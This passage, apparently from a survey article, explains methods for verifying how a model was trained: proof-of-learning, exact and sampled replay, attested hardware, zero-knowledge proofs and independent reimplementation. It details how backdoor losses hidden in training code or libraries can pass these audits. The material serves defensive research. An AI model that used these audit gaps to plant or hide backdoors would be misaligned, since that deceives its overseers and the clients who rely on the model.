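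The trainer also has to save the full weights often, which takes extra storage. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that comparing weights at every step would take more than 140 times as much storage as their own method.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address the narrower question of whether the trainer used the declared data. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance. Because models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, the verifier can check a saved model against the log: it should do unusually well on the examples listed shortly before it. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

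Checking whether a model overfits to its declared training data works better for detecting that declared data were left out than that other data were added. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can show the expected overfitting to all its declared data and still have trained on undeclared examples. They found low detection rates for added data. The triggered copies that a tampered loss computation makes are also undeclared examples.

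### Retraining by a second party

A client who suspects the trainer can ask an auditor to repeat the whole run. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer and auditor each hash the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes in a tree, so that one final hash represents the whole run. If their final hashes differ, they find the point where the runs diverged by binary search, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million saved points. A judge then repeats only the disputed part to decide who was at fault.

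Honest runs can also diverge, because computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and $100 + 0.8$ rounds to 101. Graphics cards split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different types of card split them differently. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of card, and the runs still diverged. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences can grow until the finished models make very different predictions, even if their accuracy is similar.

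A trainer and an auditor can get the same weights on different types of graphics card if both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each operation. Most of the differences between cards are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. When a result is close to halfway between two permitted values, one card might round up and the other down, so the trainer records which way each such result was rounded and the auditor rounds it the same way. In tests on three types of card, this method produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. The motivating example is a start-up that pays someone to fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2.

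Another solution is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that does this. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to pretrain a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They also had to make every machine handle extremely small numbers the same way, generate random numbers that depend only on the seed and a position, and keep the order of examples the same for any number of graphics cards. They published the dataset, a saved model for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a single step on a home computer and check that the result matches exactly.

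Gensyn, the company behind the model, puts the slowdown at about five times compared with optimised PyTorch, excluding the hashing at every step that the audit relies on. With hashing, the published speeds imply that the run on 48 graphics cards was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch would have been.

Exact replay removes the tolerance that an attacker could exploit in proof-of-learning. Donaghy and colleagues say that an auditor can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data, and that replaying the steps guarantees the model was trained exactly as declared. The claim about undisclosed data is sound, but the guarantee is too strong for tampered code, because the RepOps library, which they describe as proprietary, supplies the loss functions and optimizers as well as basic arithmetic. If one of its loss functions made copies of each batch with the trigger added, every auditor who used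 the same library would reproduce the backdoor bit for bit and report a perfect match.

Liu and Sharma reduce the computation needed by checking only a sample of training steps. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every step, and repeats a random 1% of steps during the run. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The chance of detection depends on how many steps the attacker alters. A 1% sample will almost certainly include at least one of 1,000 altered steps, but has only about a 10% chance of including any of ten.

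The system compares each sampled step with an update function that the trainer has declared. It obtains this function by extracting the compiled training program, so a backdoor loss in that program becomes part of the declared function and passes every replay. The practical version also depends on a small checking program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise how this program works and assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. Their mathematical proof uses a slower cryptographic method that does not need this assumption.

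### Attested execution in secure hardware

Secure hardware can show which program started without anyone having to rerun it. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the software inside this environment and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A remote client then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected software.

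For years, secure environments of this kind ran only on CPUs, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) works around this by splitting training between a secure CPU, which keeps the model, the optimizer and the random numbers, and an ordinary graphics card, which computes the gradients. The CPU then recomputes a random sample of the gradients to check them.

Newer graphics cards can also be part of the secure environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one recent system. The CPU and the graphics card each produce a signed report, and the card releases its encryption keys only after the reports are verified. The system also encrypts the connections between cards, so a model can be spread over several cards. Model size is therefore less of an obstacle than with cryptographic proofs, although a brief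 search found no published record of the largest model trained this way.

The hash may not cover all the training code. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that Intel's version measures a virtual machine when it is created. That first measurement cannot include a Python package that the training job downloads later. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a component that measures machine learning programs while they run. An owner could also install every package beforehand and block downloads.

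Clients also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one graphics card, because the attacker can then sign false reports.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and data, called commitments, so he can't change either later. He then expresses the training step as equations over whole numbers and proves that the committed values satisfy them all.

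The verifier can check the proof without checking every equation. Each number in a matrix product, for example, is a long sum, which the verifier can check using a method called sumcheck. The verifier sends a series of random challenges, and each one halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds, and a trainer who claimed a false total would almost certainly fail one of them.

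Proofs are fast to check but very slow to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. At that rate, one pass over CIFAR-10 in batches of 16 would take more than a month. *zkDL* (2023) is much faster. Liu and Sharma report that it takes less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters.

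Researchers have proved training steps for much larger models by using low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slowest rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and a laptop can check its final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

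The equations are a separate implementation of the training step, and whether the proof helps against tampered code depends on how they are written. If an engineer writes them from the intended loss, weights trained with a backdoor loss would have no valid proof. If software translates the existing training code into equations, they will include any backdoor loss in that code. The proof doesn't cover any data loading or augmentation that the equations leave out.

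The training procedure is at least open to inspection. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and weights but not the algorithm, which the verifier needs to check the proof. Companies that treat their training methods as trade secrets may dislike this disclosure.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a test result instead. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main calculations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Because the trainer commits first, it cannot adapt the model to the test, but the proof is no better at finding backdoors than an ordinary test.

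The table gives the largest models in this research for methods that repeat or prove training steps.

| Method | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with recorded rounding | GPT-2, 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | A second training run at higher precision |
| Exact replay of any step | Open-1B, 1.61 billion, pretraining | Training about 5 times slower, or 6.7 with hashing |
| Replay of a 1% sample | 2.02 billion, pretraining | Training up to 1.19 times slower |
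| Zero-knowledge proof of full training steps | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of low-rank fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 2 to 4 minutes per step |

Liu and Sharma's figure comes from performance tests rather than a complete training run, and the fine-tuning figure is for single steps.

### Why somebody still has to judge the code

All these methods show, with varying certainty, that stated code ran on stated data. If that code contains a backdoor loss, a successful proof only confirms that the model was trained with it. Somebody therefore still has to check that the code is sound, and even if they check carefully, the machine may run different code from what they read.

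In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it inserts a backdoor. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both additions again. The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one still contains both.

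Training code relies on several other programs, including the Python interpreter, the compiler for graphics cards and the chip maker's libraries. An owner could read every line of a loss function without discovering that one of these programs changes what the function does. The closest parallel to Thompson's self-copying compiler would be a backdoored coding model that inserted the same backdoor into the training code for its successor, but this is hypothetical.

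David Wheeler developed a defence for compilers in the 2000s, which he called diverse double-compiling. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ an unrelated compiler. Write $A(s)$ for the program that $A$ makes from $s$. The tester builds

$$A_1 = T(s), \qquad A_2 = A_1(s)$$

and compares $A_2$ with $A(s)$. The program $A_1$ has different bytes from $A$ because another compiler made it, but it should behave as the source code specifies. If $A$ does too, both should translate $s$ into exactly the same bytes. A hidden addition in $A$ would make the results differ. The unrelated compiler may have faults or even backdoors of its own, as long as they do not produce the same attack. The test establishes that the compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

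### Training with two independent implementations

An owner could try something similar by training a model twice on the same data, once with PyTorch and once with an unrelated framework such as JAX. If an attacker had tampered with only one of the frameworks, the backdoor would be in the model trained with that framework and not in the other.

The results are hard to compare. Wheeler's method ends with two programs that should be identical, but two untampered training runs in different frameworks produce different weights because the frameworks round differently, generate different random numbers from the same seed and may shuffle the examples differently.

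Comparing the models' answers is not much easier. Suppose two models trained without tampering disagree on 5% of inputs, and a semantic trigger appears in one input in 100,000. Among a million inputs, the owner would find about 50,000 ordinary disagreements and at most ten caused by the backdoor. There would be none from the backdoor if the trigger were a pixel pattern, since ordinary inputs would not contain it.

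Comparing single steps is more promising than comparing whole runs. The auditor takes the weights and the batch from a log of the real run, computes the next update with an independent implementation of the training code, and checks whether the result matches the next weights in the log. Rounding differences can't build up over a single step, so they stay tiny, and a backdoor loss would normally change the update far more. This is proof-of-learning with the extra condition that the verifier must not use the trainer's code.

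The auditor should wait until the run ends to choose which training steps to check, so that code that activates only late in training cannot avoid the check. The auditor would also need the agreed random seed to check the order of examples, the augmentation and the dropout choices. Without it, an attack that reorders the examples would pass, because each of its updates is correct for the logged batch.

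None of the published schemes described here requires this independence. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could hire a second training provider as the auditor, which is close to Wheeler's idea. But their method works inside PyTorch, and both providers must follow the same sequence of operations to get identical weights. If both had installed the same tampered library, their weights would still match and the audit would not reveal the tampering.

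Different frameworks are not fully independent either. PyTorch and JAX both use NVIDIA's libraries for much of their arithmetic on NVIDIA GPUs, so tampering with those libraries could affect both. A more likely problem is that someone copies the loss function from one framework to the other line by line, which would copy the backdoor too. The second version has to be written from a description of what the loss should be, and many research projects have no such description apart from the code.
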